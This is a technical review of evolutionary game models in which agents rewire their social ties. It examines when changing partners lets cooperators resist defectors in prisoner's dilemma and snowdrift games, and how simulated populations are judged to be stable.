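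In the model of Santos and colleagues, the time-scale ratio W sets how often individuals try to move a tie relative to how often they consider copying a partner. Suppose b = 2, c = 1 and β = 0.005. A cooperator with 30 partners, 20 of whom cooperate, earns 20 − 10 = 10. One of its partners is a defector who also has 30 partners, 10 of whom cooperate, and earns 20. If the cooperator tries to move its tie to the defector, it succeeds with a probability of 49%. If it instead compares itself with the defector, it copies the defector with a probability of 51%.

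Neither type has much of an advantage in a single contest. Cooperators are favoured because a tie between two of them is never cut, while every other tie can be challenged. Ties between cooperators therefore accumulate, and cooperators earn more. This takes many rewiring events, and if strategies change too quickly, the cooperators switch to defection before this happens.

Cooperators eliminate defectors when W is above a critical value, which is about 4 with 30 ties per agent and rises as agents have more ties. Santos and colleagues conclude that the more partners individuals have, the more quickly they must be able to adjust their ties. The number of ties per agent is most unequal around the critical value, because some agents become hubs.

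### Leaving a partner or leaving the neighbourhood

A cooperator with defecting partners could also move away. *Different Reactions to Adverse Neighborhoods in Games of Cooperation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) compared the two reactions on a grid of 3,000 sites, some of them empty. Some players were permanently "rewirers", who cut ties to defectors and replaced them with ties to players drawn at random from the whole population. The others were "migrants", who moved to a random empty site and formed ties with everyone next to it. The more defecting neighbours players had, the more likely they were to rewire or migrate. Half the players cooperated at the start, and they copied each other by the Fermi rule.

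Cooperation died out when everyone was a migrant, even in the snowdrift game, but reached high levels and sometimes took over completely when everyone was a rewirer. It did best in mixed populations, where it tended to take over with roughly 10% to 60% migrants, even when the temptation to defect was fairly large. These results required a reasonably dense population. With only 40% of the sites occupied, cooperation at best stayed near its starting level, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that migration let defectors reach and destroy the sparse clusters.

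They argue that once clusters have formed, cooperators protect them from invasion by cutting ties with defectors. Cooperators at the edge replace their defecting partners with other cooperators, many of them inside the cluster, so members at the edge and in the interior both earn more. The defectors outside have few cooperators left to exploit. A defector that gets into a cluster also loses its advantage once the cooperators around it have switched to defecting. In the grid example, the original defector's earnings fell from 12 to 0 in this way.

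The final networks fit this account. As long as migrants made up less than about 60% of the population, cooperators dealt almost entirely with other cooperators, and defectors always ended up among defectors. But Zhang and colleagues inferred the shielding from how the simulations ended and did not test it by adding defectors to a finished cluster.

Cooperation also depends on how far agents can look for new partners. In *Coevolution of Cooperation and Partner Rewiring Range in Spatial Social Networks* (Khoo, Fu and Pauls, 2016), agents on a grid had some permanent ties to their nearest neighbours and some ties that they could move. When agents could look for new partners anywhere, cooperators attracted partners from across the population and cooperation prospered. When they could look only nearby, rewiring helped cooperation for a while but did not sustain it, so a short simulation could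 have made cooperation look established when it was not. Searching only nearby also limited each agent to 24 partners, which kept cooperators from becoming large hubs, and Khoo and colleagues concluded that the population was more vulnerable to invasion by defectors.

### Whether faster rewiring always helps

In the model of Santos and colleagues, cooperators win at any rewiring speed above a critical value. Perc and Szolnoki contrast this with a model by Feng Fu and co-workers, in which cooperation does best at an intermediate speed. In Fu's model, only cooperators can drop defectors, and cooperators who do so pick new partners at random from the whole population.

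Lee, Malik and Mucha (2018), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games coevolving on adaptive networks*, analysed the same model further. Each step updates one tie between a cooperator and a defector. Either one of the two copies the other, or the cooperator replaces the defector with a random new partner. The process ends when no such ties remain, leaving cooperators and defectors in separate groups. Each group is then safe from the other, because agents copy only along ties and the rules allow no new ones.

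This ending suggests why rewiring can be too fast. If nearly every step is a change of partner, the network splits before many defectors have copied a cooperator. The cooperators are then safe from defectors, but their share stays close to its starting value. If rewiring is too slow, defectors exploit cooperators and spread.

In another model, published by Zimmermann and colleagues in 2004, only ties between two defectors can change. According to Perc and Szolnoki, cooperators dominated almost completely even when a defector looked for a new partner only 1% of the time, and both slow and fast rewiring supported cooperation well. Cooperators in that model never drop a defector, so shielding at the edge cannot be the only way changing ties helps them.

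Some researchers report that cooperation flourishes above a threshold speed, and others that it does so in a "Goldilocks zone" of intermediate speeds. Bara, Turrini and Andrighetto (2022), in *Enabling imitation-based cooperation in dynamic social networks*, set out to explain such disagreements. By changing the assumptions in a common set of equations, they reproduced a threshold and also an intermediate range that favoured defection. They argue that both kinds of result can be correct under different, equally reasonable assumptions, and suspect that many such results arise because researchers stop after a limited number of rounds. Experiments with people have not settled the matter, although *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* found the most cooperation at intermediate rates of change.

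Their models agree more closely on the shape of the network: cooperators form a densely connected core, and defectors attach to its outside with few ties to one another. In the simplest version, each step picks two agents at random, and one of them forms a tie if the other cooperates or cuts any existing tie if the other defects. Eventually all cooperators are tied to each other, and no defectors are. Ties between cooperators and defectors keep forming and breaking, so on average half of the possible ones exist at any time.

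Bara and colleagues held strategies fixed when they illustrated this structure, so the shape alone does not show that the core would survive if agents could copy each other. The payoffs suggest the core's size matters. In a population of 100 with b = 3 and c = 1, suppose 60 agents cooperate. Each has 59 cooperating partners and on average 20 defecting ones, so it earns 98, while a defector has on average 30 cooperating partners and earns 90. If only 40 agents cooperate, a cooperator earns 48 and a defector earns 60. The core has the same shape in both cases, but imitation would favour cooperation only in the larger one. A mathematical analysis of very fast rewiring leads to a similar threshold.

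### The claim that defectors cannot invade

Perc and Szolnoki state in their review that "defectors cannot invade a cluster of cooperators", referring specifically to the model in *Emergence of multilevel selection in the prisoner's dilemma game* (2009). An agent that copies another's strategy loses all its ties except the one to the agent it copied. After every τ rounds, each agent can form a tie to a random agent. Szolnoki and Perc (2009), in *Resolving social dilemmas on evolving random networks*, stress that the rule treats cooperators and defectors alike, so it does not favour cooperators by design.

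Suppose the population has separated into groups of cooperators and groups of defectors, and a random tie joins a cooperator with four cooperating partners to a defector with none. With b = 3 and c = 1, the cooperator earns 8 − 1 = 7 and the defector earns 3. Agents in this model copy only partners who earn more, so only the defector can switch. When it does, it loses its ties to other defectors and joins the cooperators' group. As more random ties form, the same thing happens to other defectors until their group breaks up.

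The claim is too strong for a cooperator with few partners. A cooperator with only one cooperating partner would earn 2 − 1 = 1 and could copy the defector. But it would then lose its tie to that partner, so defection could not spread through that tie to the rest of the group. Much of the protection comes from this automatic loss of ties, which does not happen on a fixed grid or in the model of Santos and colleagues.

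The argument also requires a large τ, so that agents copy each other many times between new ties and the groups stay nearly uniform. If ties formed faster, a defector could gain three cooperating partners and earn 9. A cooperator with four cooperating and three defecting partners would earn only 5, and defection would spread. Copying must also depend on payoffs, since the mechanism may weaken if copying becomes nearly random, according to *Emergence of multilevel selection in the prisoner's dilemma game*.

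Finally, the argument assumes that defectors come from outside the cluster. Suppose instead that a cooperator mutates into a defector and keeps its ties to four cooperating partners, each of which has three other cooperating partners. The new defector earns 12 and its partners earn 5, so they begin to copy it. Each partner that switches loses its other ties and no longer adds to the original defector's earnings, which fall to 9, then 6, then 3. The last partner now earns more than the original defector, which can copy it and cooperate again. The cluster survives, but three of its former members are now defectors with no partners until the next random ties form.

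## Why fast tie changes can make cooperation resist invasion

If a defector's partners leave before anyone copies it, its earnings depend on the average number of ties it can hold. In *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak (2006) used this idea to calculate how many defectors a cooperative population can withstand. They call this process of changing ties active linking.

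### How many ties each kind of pair keeps

Any two agents in the model can have a tie. A pair without one forms it at a rate α_i × α_j, where α is an agent's propensity to form ties, and an existing tie breaks at a rate γ_ij that depends on the strategies of the two agents. If N_ij is the number of possible ties between types i and j, and X_ij is the number that exist, then

dX_ij/dt = α_i α_j (N_ij − X_ij) − γ_ij X_ij

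The first term counts new ties and the second counts broken ones. The two balance when the share of possible ties that exist is

φ_ij = α_i α_j / (α_i α_j + γ_ij)

In the main example of Pacheco and colleagues, cooperators and defectors both have a propensity of 0.4 to form ties. Every kind of tie therefore forms at a rate of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and only the loss rates differ.

| Pair | Loss rate γ | Share of possible ties that exist, φ |
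|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators (CC) | 0.10 | 0.615 |
| Cooperator and defector (CD) | 0.80 | 0.167 |
| Two defectors (DD) | 0.32 | 0.333 |

A tie between two cooperators lasts 10 units of time on average, and a tie between a cooperator and a defector lasts 1.25.

### The dilemma becomes a coordination game

When linking is much faster than copying, the ties settle at these shares before anyone changes strategy. An agent's average earnings from each potential partner are then the ordinary payoff multiplied by φ. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the payoffs change as follows:

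| | Original payoff | Payoff × φ |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with a cooperator | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Cooperator with a defector | −0.5 | −0.08 |
| Defector with a cooperator | 1 | 0.17 |
| Defector with a defector | 0 | 0 |

Strategies now spread as they would in a well-mixed population playing the game in the right-hand column. A rare defector among cooperators earns 0.17 per potential partner, while the cooperators earn 0.31, so defection does not spread. A rare cooperator among defectors loses 0.08 per potential partner, while the defectors earn about nothing, so cooperation does not spread either. The prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game, in which both strategies are evolutionarily stable.

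In a population of 99 cooperators and one defector, for example, the defector has 16.5 ties on average and earns 16.5, while each cooperator has about 60 ties and earns about 30. If everyone were permanently tied to everyone else, the defector would earn 99 and each cooperator 48.5.

Cooperation resists a rare defector whenever (b − c)φ_CC > bφ_CD. Dividing both sides by bφ_CC gives 1 − c/b > φ_CD/φ_CC. Pacheco and colleagues define a measure of assortment,

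r = (φ_CC − φ_CD) / φ_CC

which turns the condition into r > c/b. The measure is 0 if cooperators are as likely to be tied to a defector as to another cooperator, and 1 if they are never tied to defectors. Here r is 0.73 and c/b is 0.5, so the condition holds with some room to spare. It has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, under which natural selection favours helping a relative if the relatedness exceeds c/b. How long ties between defectors last makes no difference, because two defectors give each other nothing.

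### How many defectors it takes

If x is the share of cooperators in a large population, a cooperator earns x(b − c)φ_CC − (1 − x)cφ_CD per potential partner and a defector earns xbφ_CD. The two are equal at

x* = c(1 − r) / [r(b − c)]

which is 37% in the example. (The caption to the simulation results puts it at about 35%.) Above that share cooperators earn more and tend to take over, and below it defectors do. A fully cooperative population should therefore recover from any invasion in which defectors make up less than about 63%, and collapse after a larger one.

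In a finite population, luck also matters. Pacheco and colleagues let two agents drawn from the whole population compare earnings under the Fermi rule, with β = 0.1. Their model implies these chances of a takeover in a population of 100:

| Start | Takeover by | Everyone always tied | Fast linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 defector, 99 cooperators | Defectors | 99% | About 5 in 10²⁰ |
| 50 of each | Cooperators | Practically 0 | 96% |
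| 1 cooperator, 99 defectors | Cooperators | Practically 0 | About 1 in 180 million |

Fast linking makes a single defector's chance of displacing established cooperators far smaller than the 1% expected from luck alone, but it does not explain how a lone cooperator could get cooperation started. The size of this reduction depends on β, which sets how strongly earnings influence copying. If β were 0.01, one defector would take over about once in 3,300 attempts.

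The same linking rates help cooperation more in the snowdrift game. With b = 1 and c = 0.8, cooperators earn more than defectors whatever their share of the population, so there is no threshold and cooperation can spread from a single cooperator.

### How fast ties have to change

The derivation treats linking as infinitely faster than copying. To find out how fast linking must be, Pacheco and colleagues simulated 100 agents, half of them cooperators. Every agent began with ties to all the others. They varied W, the ratio of the time scale for strategies to the time scale for active linking (T_s/T_a), and ran 100 simulations at each value. When linking was very fast, the share of runs that ended in full cooperation matched the theory. When it was very slow, the results matched those for an unchanging network, on which defectors win.

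The paper gives two inconsistent ranges for the changeover. The text places it where T_s/T_a is between 0.01 and 0.1, so ties could change ten times more slowly than strategies and still protect cooperation. The caption gives the same range for the inverse ratio, T_a/T_s, which would mean that ties have to change at least ten times faster than strategies. The text is more likely to be right, because the caption also uses T_s/T_a to describe the runs, and only the text's version fits the claim that the theory holds over a much wider range than expected. On either reading, the theory is accurate when ties change more than a hundred times as fast as strategies.

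These simulations started from an even mixture, not from settled cooperation. A cooperator that switches to defection in a settled population keeps its old ties at first. In the example, it would start with about 61 ties, all to cooperators, and earn about 61 while the other cooperators earned 30. According to the linking equation, its ties would fall below 30 after about 1.2 units of time, and its advantage would disappear. Linking is fast enough to protect settled cooperation if few agents copy the defector in that time.

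Other models suggest that the result does not require extremely fast tie changes. In the model of Santos and colleagues, a W of about 4 was enough. The critical starting share in the model of Wu and colleagues comes from a coordination game much like that of Pacheco and colleagues, although its agents copy only their neighbours. Wu and colleagues' simulations matched the theory when linking was fast and selection strong, but not when linking was slow or selection weak. Under weak selection, cooperation sometimes did better than predicted. Cooperation in this model also benefits when ties between defectors break easily, which Wu and colleagues found counterintuitive because it frees defectors to look for cooperators to exploit.

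*Opinion dynamics on biased dynamical networks* (2024) drops the assumption that ties change much faster than agents do. It finds that a preference for ties to like-minded people still corresponds to a coordination game, and that the rewiring probability acts like a change in the strength of selection. But its agents adopt opinions based on popularity rather than payoffs, so the result does not directly apply to the prisoner's dilemma.

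### Where the protection comes from

Pacheco and colleagues build the protection into their model by choosing the loss rates, so Perc and Szolnoki's warning about built-in answers applies. If all ties broke equally easily, r would be 0 and defectors would invade. The derivation is still useful because it shows how large the difference in loss rates has to be for cooperators to resist invasion.

If a tie between two cooperators lasts p times as long as a tie between a cooperator and a defector, then

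r = (p − 1) / (p + θ)

where θ is the average lifetime of a tie between cooperators multiplied by the rate at which ties form. In the example, p is 8 and θ is 10 × 0.16 = 1.6. With b = 2c, cooperation resists defectors only if p is above 3.6, so agents must be considerably quicker to leave defectors than to leave cooperators.

Pacheco and colleagues also consider a less arbitrary rule that makes a tie's lifetime proportional to the two partners' average payoff. A cooperator and a defector together earn b − c, half of what two cooperators earn, so p is 2. Cooperation then requires b/c to exceed 2 + θ, or 3.6 if θ is still 1.6. Defectors would therefore invade in the main example, where the benefit is only twice the cost.

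The formula also shows that agents can form ties too quickly for cooperation to remain stable. A higher propensity to form ties raises θ and lowers r, because a defector that loses a partner soon gets the tie back. With the loss rates in the example, cooperation stops being stable once both types' propensities rise from 0.4 to about 0.77. Yet agents in a cooperative population earn more by forming more ties, and *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks* shows that cooperation can undermine itself when such linking habits evolve.

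### Mistakes, costs and averages

The loss rates also depend on agents being able to tell cooperators from defectors. Suppose they mistake a cooperator for a defector, or the reverse, 10% of the time. The average loss rate then rises from 0.10 to 0.17 for ties between cooperators and falls from 0.80 to 0.73 for ties between a cooperator and a defector. This raises the threshold from 37% cooperators to 59%. If they misjudge partners about 21% of the time, r falls below c/b and even a single defector can invade.

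In the model, agents find and keep partners for free. A charge for each new tie would not necessarily hurt cooperation, since a lone defector has to replace its ties more than twice as often as the cooperators around it. A charge for maintaining ties would fall mainly on cooperators, who have more of them. In the example, cooperation would survive a maintenance charge of up to about 0.31 per tie, or roughly three fifths of the cost of cooperating. Both calculations assume that agents would still make and break ties at the same rates, but the charges might change those rates.

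A more serious limitation is that cooperators win only by having more ties. They earn about 0.5 per tie, whereas the lone defector earns 1. If agents compared their average earnings per tie instead of their totals, a lone defector in a large cooperative population would always do better, however fast ties changed. With the linking rates in the example and b = 2c, defection would then win from any starting point. With b = 3c, a population that began with enough cooperators would settle at about 73% cooperation.

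Yoshino and Masuda (2010), in *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma*, found that active linking still enhances cooperation when payoffs are normalised. This fits the calculation for averages, in which cooperation can be common even though a population of only cooperators cannot keep defectors out. Whether totals or averages are more realistic depends on the setting. A trader with sixty customers is better off than one with sixteen, but someone with limited time may not gain much from a sixtieth friend.

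Fast tie changes can also harm cooperation when ties respond to payoffs rather than strategies. In *Payoff-Driven Coevolution and Oscillatory Dynamics in Hypergraph* (2026), agents play in groups, and their earnings determine how many groups they can join. When the groups adapted too slowly, cooperators had too little support to expand, and when the groups adapted too quickly, frequent contact with defectors destroyed the cooperative clusters. Under some conditions, cooperation repeatedly grew and collapsed. Agents in this model do not leave others for defecting, so faster change does not reliably separate cooperators from defectors.

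Ideally, a model would derive the linking rates from what agents learn about their partners. *Replicator Dynamics of Co-Evolving Networks* (Galstyan, Kianercy and Allahverdyan, 2011) derives equations for agents that learn both whom to play and how to play from their payoffs. However, its two worked examples have three agents with fixed strategies, and neither is a prisoner's dilemma.

### Partial defectors

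Agents in the active-linking model either cooperate fully or not at all. In *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (Russell, Nugent and Bara, 2026), they can cooperate at any level from 0 to 1. The strength of a tie quickly adjusts to the average of the two partners' levels, so it is 1 between two full cooperators, 0.5 between a full cooperator and a full defector, and 0 between two full defectors.

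For a population of full cooperators and full defectors, these strengths serve as φ and give r = 0.5. Under the formula of Pacheco and colleagues, the threshold is then c/(b − c). Russell and colleagues derive the same expression by a different method. If b = 4c, a third of the population has to cooperate.

But an agent that cooperates slightly less than its partners is harder to keep out than a full defector. With b = 2.5 and c = 1, a full cooperator among full cooperators earns 1.5 per partner. A full defector has ties of half strength and earns only 1.25. An agent that cooperates at a level of 0.9 has ties of strength 0.95 and earns 0.95 × (2.5 − 0.9) = 1.52, because it saves a tenth of the cost while its ties weaken by only a twentieth. The population therefore resists full defection but not a small reduction in cooperation. In this model, such reductions raise an agent's payoff unless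 b exceeds 3c.

Russell and colleagues prove that if b is at least 3c, total cooperation never falls when the initial share of cooperators lies between c/(b − c) and 1 − c/(b − c). When b = 4c, that range is one third to two thirds. The proof therefore does not cover a largely cooperative population with a few defectors, the case that matters most for persistence.

Without random changes in behaviour, every population in the model ends up at a single level of cooperation within the range it started with. Small random changes let agents discover levels outside that range. In simulations with these changes and b = 4c, the population drifted towards cooperation if ties adjusted and towards defection if they were fixed. These simulations go further than the theory of Pacheco and colleagues because the random changes never stop.

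However, the accompanying proofs apply to much noisier populations. Russell and colleagues prove that a steady distribution of cooperation levels exists if the variance of the noise is above 4, and that it is unique and stable if the noise is even stronger. One of their main numerical examples uses a variance of 0.01. On a scale from 0 to 1, a variance above 4 would scatter agents across nearly the whole range. The proofs therefore do not establish that the highly cooperative states in the simulations are stable.

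### Networks that change regardless of behaviour

Ties also change for reasons unrelated to cooperation, as when people move to another city. Su, McAvoy and Plotkin (2023) showed in *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* that such changes can favour cooperation even if no one chooses partners, although one might expect the changes to break up clusters and expose cooperators to defectors.

In their main example, one half of the population is densely connected, and the members of the other half are tied only to a single hub. One tie joins the halves, and from time to time they swap structures. If the network never changes, a lone defector is more likely to take over a cooperative population than a lone cooperator is to take over a defecting one, whatever the ratio of benefit to cost (b/c). If the halves swap about as often as each agent updates its strategy, the lone cooperator is more likely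 to take over once b/c exceeds about 7.

This protects cooperation much less than active linking does. Su and colleagues assume weak selection, so a lone defector's chance of taking over stays close to 1/N, as it does under the b/c > k rule for fixed networks.

Clusters may not be the best arrangement for cooperation when networks change in this way. Tian, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Promoting collective intelligence*, compared several kinds of changing network and found that networks with a single star, in which one hub connects to the other nodes, favoured cooperation more than networks with clusters.

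Exact theory has advanced quickly for fixed networks and for some changing ones, but mostly under weak selection. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) explain in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* that under stronger selection, the computation grows exponentially with population size, except on special networks such as stars. They say that work to extend the theory to strategies and other features that evolve together is still in progress. Selection strength also affects the outcome. In their example on a grid of 10,000 agents, one strategy soon took over when selection was weak, but cooperators and defectors coexisted when it was ten times stronger. To study agents that respond strongly to payoffs and change partners at moderate speed, researchers still rely mainly on simulations.

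## How simulated societies are declared stable, and how long the state lasts

Researchers need a rule for deciding when a simulated population has settled. Some fix the running time in advance. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, ran games on fixed networks for 15,000 steps and averaged the share of cooperators over the last 1,000. Others wait until agents stop changing strategy. Either rule can show that a population has stopped changing, or seems to have, but not how it would respond to a new defector or how long a mixture of strategies would have lasted if the simulation had continued.

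Pestelacci and colleagues (2008) describe their stopping rule precisely, and the agents in their model learn from experience which partners to leave. How long a tie lasts therefore depends on what the agents earn from each other, whereas in the model of Pacheco and colleagues the modeller chooses how long each kind of tie lasts.

### Trust, satisfaction and introductions

The model has 1,000 agents on a random network, with an average of 5, 10 or 20 ties each. Half of the agents, chosen at random, start as cooperators. Each tie has two weights, agent i's trust in its neighbour j (f_ij) and j's trust in i (f_ji), which range from 0 to 1 and start at 0.5. An agent's satisfaction is its average trust in its neighbours.

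When an agent's turn comes, it considers changing its strategy with probability 1 − q, or changing a tie with probability q. The values of q in the main simulations were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which correspond to time-scale ratios of 0.25, 1 and 4. An agent that considers changing a tie goes through these steps:

1. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and goes ahead only if the number is at least as high as its satisfaction. An agent with a satisfaction of 0.9 therefore goes ahead one time in ten.
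2. It picks a neighbour j with a probability proportional to 1 − f_ij, so it is most likely to pick one that it distrusts.
3. The neighbour may object, in which case the tie stays.
4. If the tie breaks, the agent asks another neighbour, usually one it trusts, for an introduction. That neighbour proposes one of its own neighbours, again favouring those it trusts. If the agent already has a tie to the proposed partner, it asks that partner for an introduction in turn. If this also fails, it forms a tie to a random agent.

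The published description of the third step is inconsistent. Pestelacci and colleagues give 1 − (f_ij + f_ji)/2 as the probability that j refuses to let go of the tie, which would make refusal most likely when the two neighbours trust each other least. But they then explain that a tie is less likely to break if j values i, which is true only if the formula is the probability that the cut succeeds. Pestelacci's doctoral thesis, *Emergence of Cooperation on Static and Dynamic Networks* (2010), which includes the 2008 article, describes the formula as the probability of removing the tie. The calculations below use that reading.

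After each turn, the agent and its neighbours adjust their trust in each other. Agent i's trust in j changes by

(π_ij − π̄_ij) / [k_i × (π_max − π_min)]

where π_ij is what i earned from j, π̄_ij is what i would have earned if j had used the other strategy, and k_i is the number of ties i has. π_max and π_min are the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. Trust therefore depends on how the partner behaved, not on how well the agent is doing overall. It also changes more slowly in agents with many ties.

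With ten ties per agent and payoffs of T = 1.8, R = 1, P = 0.1 and S = 0, the rule treats the three kinds of tie very differently:

| Tie | Change in trust per update | Chance that an attempted cut succeeds once trust has reached its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | Both rise by 0.056 | 0% |
| Cooperator and defector | The cooperator's falls by 0.056 and the defector's rises by 0.094 | 50% |
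| Two defectors | Both fall by 0.094 | 100% |

Ties between cooperators become permanent, and ties between defectors break at the first attempt. A defector can keep its tie to a cooperator half the time, no matter how little the cooperator trusts it.

Strategies spread by local replicator dynamics. The model subtracts from every payoff the amount a player could guarantee itself, which is P in the prisoner's dilemma, so that adding a constant to all payoffs doesn't change the results.

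### The test for a settled population

Pestelacci and colleagues measure time in macrosteps, each long enough for every agent to have one turn on average. They say a population has reached a pseudo-equilibrium if no agent has changed strategy for 150 macrosteps, which is 150,000 turns. They ran each simulation for at most 20,000 macrosteps, and ended it early if all the agents were using the same strategy.

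The test is less demanding at high rewiring rates. An agent considers changing its strategy about 120 times in 150 macrosteps at q = 0.2, but only about 30 times at q = 0.8.

The larger limitation is that nothing disturbs the population during the wait. Agents change strategy only by copying, so once all of them cooperate, none can defect again, however long the test runs. Even if mutation produced a defector once every 1,000 macrosteps on average, 86% of waits of this length would pass without one.

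Pestelacci's thesis, from the same group, defines "pseudo-equilibrium" more loosely, as a state in which the population still shows small fluctuations but they do not affect its long-term trend. A population could meet this definition while agents were still changing strategy.

### Where cooperation took over

Pestelacci and colleagues held R at 1 and S at 0 and varied T from 1 to 2 and P from 0 to 1, with 50 runs for each combination. Cooperation did well in a small but significant part of this range. They found that:

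- cooperation increased with the rewiring rate. At q = 0.2 it was about as common as in the group's earlier simulations on fixed social networks, and at 0.5 and 0.8 it was considerably more common.
- cooperation became weaker as the average number of ties rose from 5 to 20.
- cooperation was easy to reach at T = 1.1 and P = 0.1. It was harder to reach, but still occurred, when T rose to 1.8. When T stayed at 1.1 and P rose to 0.4, defection prevailed.

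The last result shows that a high payoff for mutual defection (P) can endanger cooperation, as can the temptation to exploit a cooperator. When P is high, defectors lose less by ending up together.

Every run of the prisoner's dilemma ended in either full cooperation or full defection. The published maps show averages over 50 runs, so a cooperation level of 60% means that about 30 runs ended in full cooperation, not that 60% of the agents cooperated in a typical run.

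In the final networks of cooperative populations, agents' neighbours were much more likely to be connected to each other than in a random network. At T = 1.8, some cooperators had far more ties than average. One typical cluster had a highly connected cooperator at its centre, with many ties among the agents around it. At lower rewiring rates, the number of ties varied more between agents. Pestelacci and colleagues explain that cooperation took longer to win in these runs, so the network had more time to change.

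They conclude that dense clusters protect cooperators because defectors find them harder to dissolve. This plausibly explains how cooperation won, but the finished clusters are not proof of it, since no defectors remained to dissolve them. Density also arises in this model because agents find new partners through introductions, which tend to join two neighbours of the same agent. Dense clusters also existed in populations that had just reached full defection, and they dissolved later as defectors kept leaving each other.

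In the thesis, Pestelacci acknowledges that the rewiring rule is biased towards cooperation, and writes that replacing a broken tie with one to a random agent would not promote clusters in the same way.

### Frozen strategies and moving ties

Pestelacci and colleagues say that the system never becomes totally stable and only reaches states that last a long time, so they call these states pseudo-equilibria. This seems to conflict with their other statement that a population cannot return to defection once it has reached full cooperation.

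The two statements are compatible if the first is about the whole system, including its ties, and the second is only about strategies. In a population of cooperators, strategies no longer change, but ties can still change for a while because agents sometimes leave neighbours they do not yet fully trust. With the payoffs in the table, trust between two cooperators rises from 0.5 to 1 in nine updates. Under the published rules, once all trust has reached 1, every agent is fully satisfied and the ties stop changing too.

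Full defection is the only state in which the network keeps changing. Strategies cannot change there either, but trust falls to 0 and agents keep leaving each other. In some very long runs, the average number of ties rose from 10 to about 12.

Full cooperation is therefore an absorbing state, so nothing changes once a simulation reaches it. But to test whether the clusters protect cooperation, researchers have to add a defector to them.

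### One defector placed by hand

The published rules allow a rough calculation of what would happen first, though this is not a simulation result. Suppose everyone cooperates, every agent has ten ties and all trust is 1. One agent then switches to defection, with the same payoffs as before. The defector earns 10 × 1.8 = 18, while each neighbour earns 9 from its nine other partners and nothing from the defector.

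When a neighbour considers changing its strategy, it has a 1 in 10 chance of comparing itself with the defector. If it does, then under the formula of Luthi and colleagues it copies the defector with a probability equal to the difference in their earnings divided by the largest possible difference. Here that probability is 9/18, so the neighbour has a 5% chance of copying the defector each time it considers changing.

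The chance of cutting the tie starts at zero, because the neighbours are fully satisfied. Each update lowers a neighbour's trust in the defector by 1/18. After n updates, up to 18:

- the neighbour's satisfaction is 1 − n/180, so it goes ahead with probability n/180.
- it picks the defector for certain, because it fully trusts everyone else.
- the cut succeeds with probability n/36, because the defector still trusts the neighbour completely.

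| Trust updates so far | Chance of copying, per strategy decision | Chance of cutting, per tie decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.015% |
| 9 | 5% | 1.25% |
| 18 | 5% | 5% |

Rewiring speed then determines how often neighbours make each kind of decision. At q = 0.8, they make four tie decisions for every strategy decision, so cutting becomes as likely as copying after nine updates. Trust in a given tie updates about twice per macrostep, so nine updates take four or five macrosteps. At q = 0.5, cutting becomes as likely as copying after 18 updates, and at q = 0.2 copying is always more likely.

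If the defector's earnings stay the same until a neighbour copies it or cuts it off, the probability that copying happens first is roughly 97% at q = 0.2, 85% at q = 0.5 and 50% at q = 0.8. These figures depend on how the article's ambiguous wording about refusals is read. If neighbours could refuse with the probability it literally states, early cuts would nearly always succeed, and the figure for q = 0.8 would fall to about 36%.

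After losing one of its ten ties, the defector still earns 16.2 from the other nine. Its remaining neighbours have a reason to copy it until six of the original ten have left. At q = 0.8 that would take roughly 30 macrosteps, long enough for another agent or two to copy the defector.

The weakness comes from the satisfaction rule. An agent with nine good partners and one bad one is 90% satisfied, so it usually does nothing about the bad one. At the start of a simulation, when about half of its partners defect, an agent following the same rule is much quicker to leave partners. An established cluster therefore reacts to a defector more slowly than the population that formed it did. Agents with 20 ties would react even more slowly, because their trust falls half as fast.

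The calculation shows that full trust gives little protection in the first few macrosteps, when a defector earns the most. But none of this shows that defection would take over. The defector loses income from each neighbour that copies it, and cooperators that leave find new partners through agents they trust. T = 1.8 is also a hard case, because cooperation was difficult to reach there to begin with.

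### Disturbances in the group's later work

Pestelacci and colleagues left stronger disturbances to future work, and the University of Lausanne group returned to the question within a year. *Mutual Trust and Cooperation in the Evolutionary Hawks-Doves Game* (Tomassini, Pestelacci and Luthi, 2009) used the same rules for trust and rewiring but a different game, Hawks-Doves, also called the snowdrift game.

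After populations had reached full cooperation, the best-connected 30% of agents were switched to defection all at once. At T = 1.6 and S = 0.4, cooperation fell considerably but recovered completely in all 50 runs at each of the three rewiring rates (q = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8). At T = 1.9 and S = 0.1, one of the hardest cases for cooperation, it fell below 10%. It still recovered at q = 0.5 and q = 0.8, but at q = 0.2 half the runs ended in permanent defection.

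Tomassini and colleagues conclude that cooperation is "extremely stable" once cooperative networks have emerged, and they hope this is encouraging for real societies. Their experiment starts with established cooperation and then tries to disrupt it, which tests persistence much better than waiting for strategies to stop changing. Cooperation also recovered more easily when rewiring was faster, which fits their explanation that defection has less time to spread before cooperators leave.

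However, cooperation recovers much more easily in the snowdrift game than in the prisoner's dilemma. With S = 0.1 and P = 0, a cooperator surrounded by defectors earns something from each of them, while defectors earn nothing from each other. In the same model, cooperation could usually spread even when only 1% of the agents cooperated at the start, so it should often recover from 10%. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone cooperator earns less than the defectors around it, so we can't infer from this result whether cooperation would recover there.

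In the hardest region, switching the best-connected 30% of a defecting population to cooperation could also lead to full cooperation, so a large enough shock could overturn either uniform population there. Each experiment applied only one shock, after which the population had as long as it needed to recover.

Pestelacci's thesis includes a similar test with a pure coordination game, in which two conventions are equally good and agents only need to match their partners. A population of 100 agents split into two clusters, each with its own convention. After some agents in one cluster switched to the other convention, the clusters broke up into several mixed groups, and the population later separated into two clusters again, though of different sizes. The test shows that rewiring can restore a divided network, but it doesn't show that rewiring can protect cooperators, because no agent in this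 game gains by exploiting a partner.

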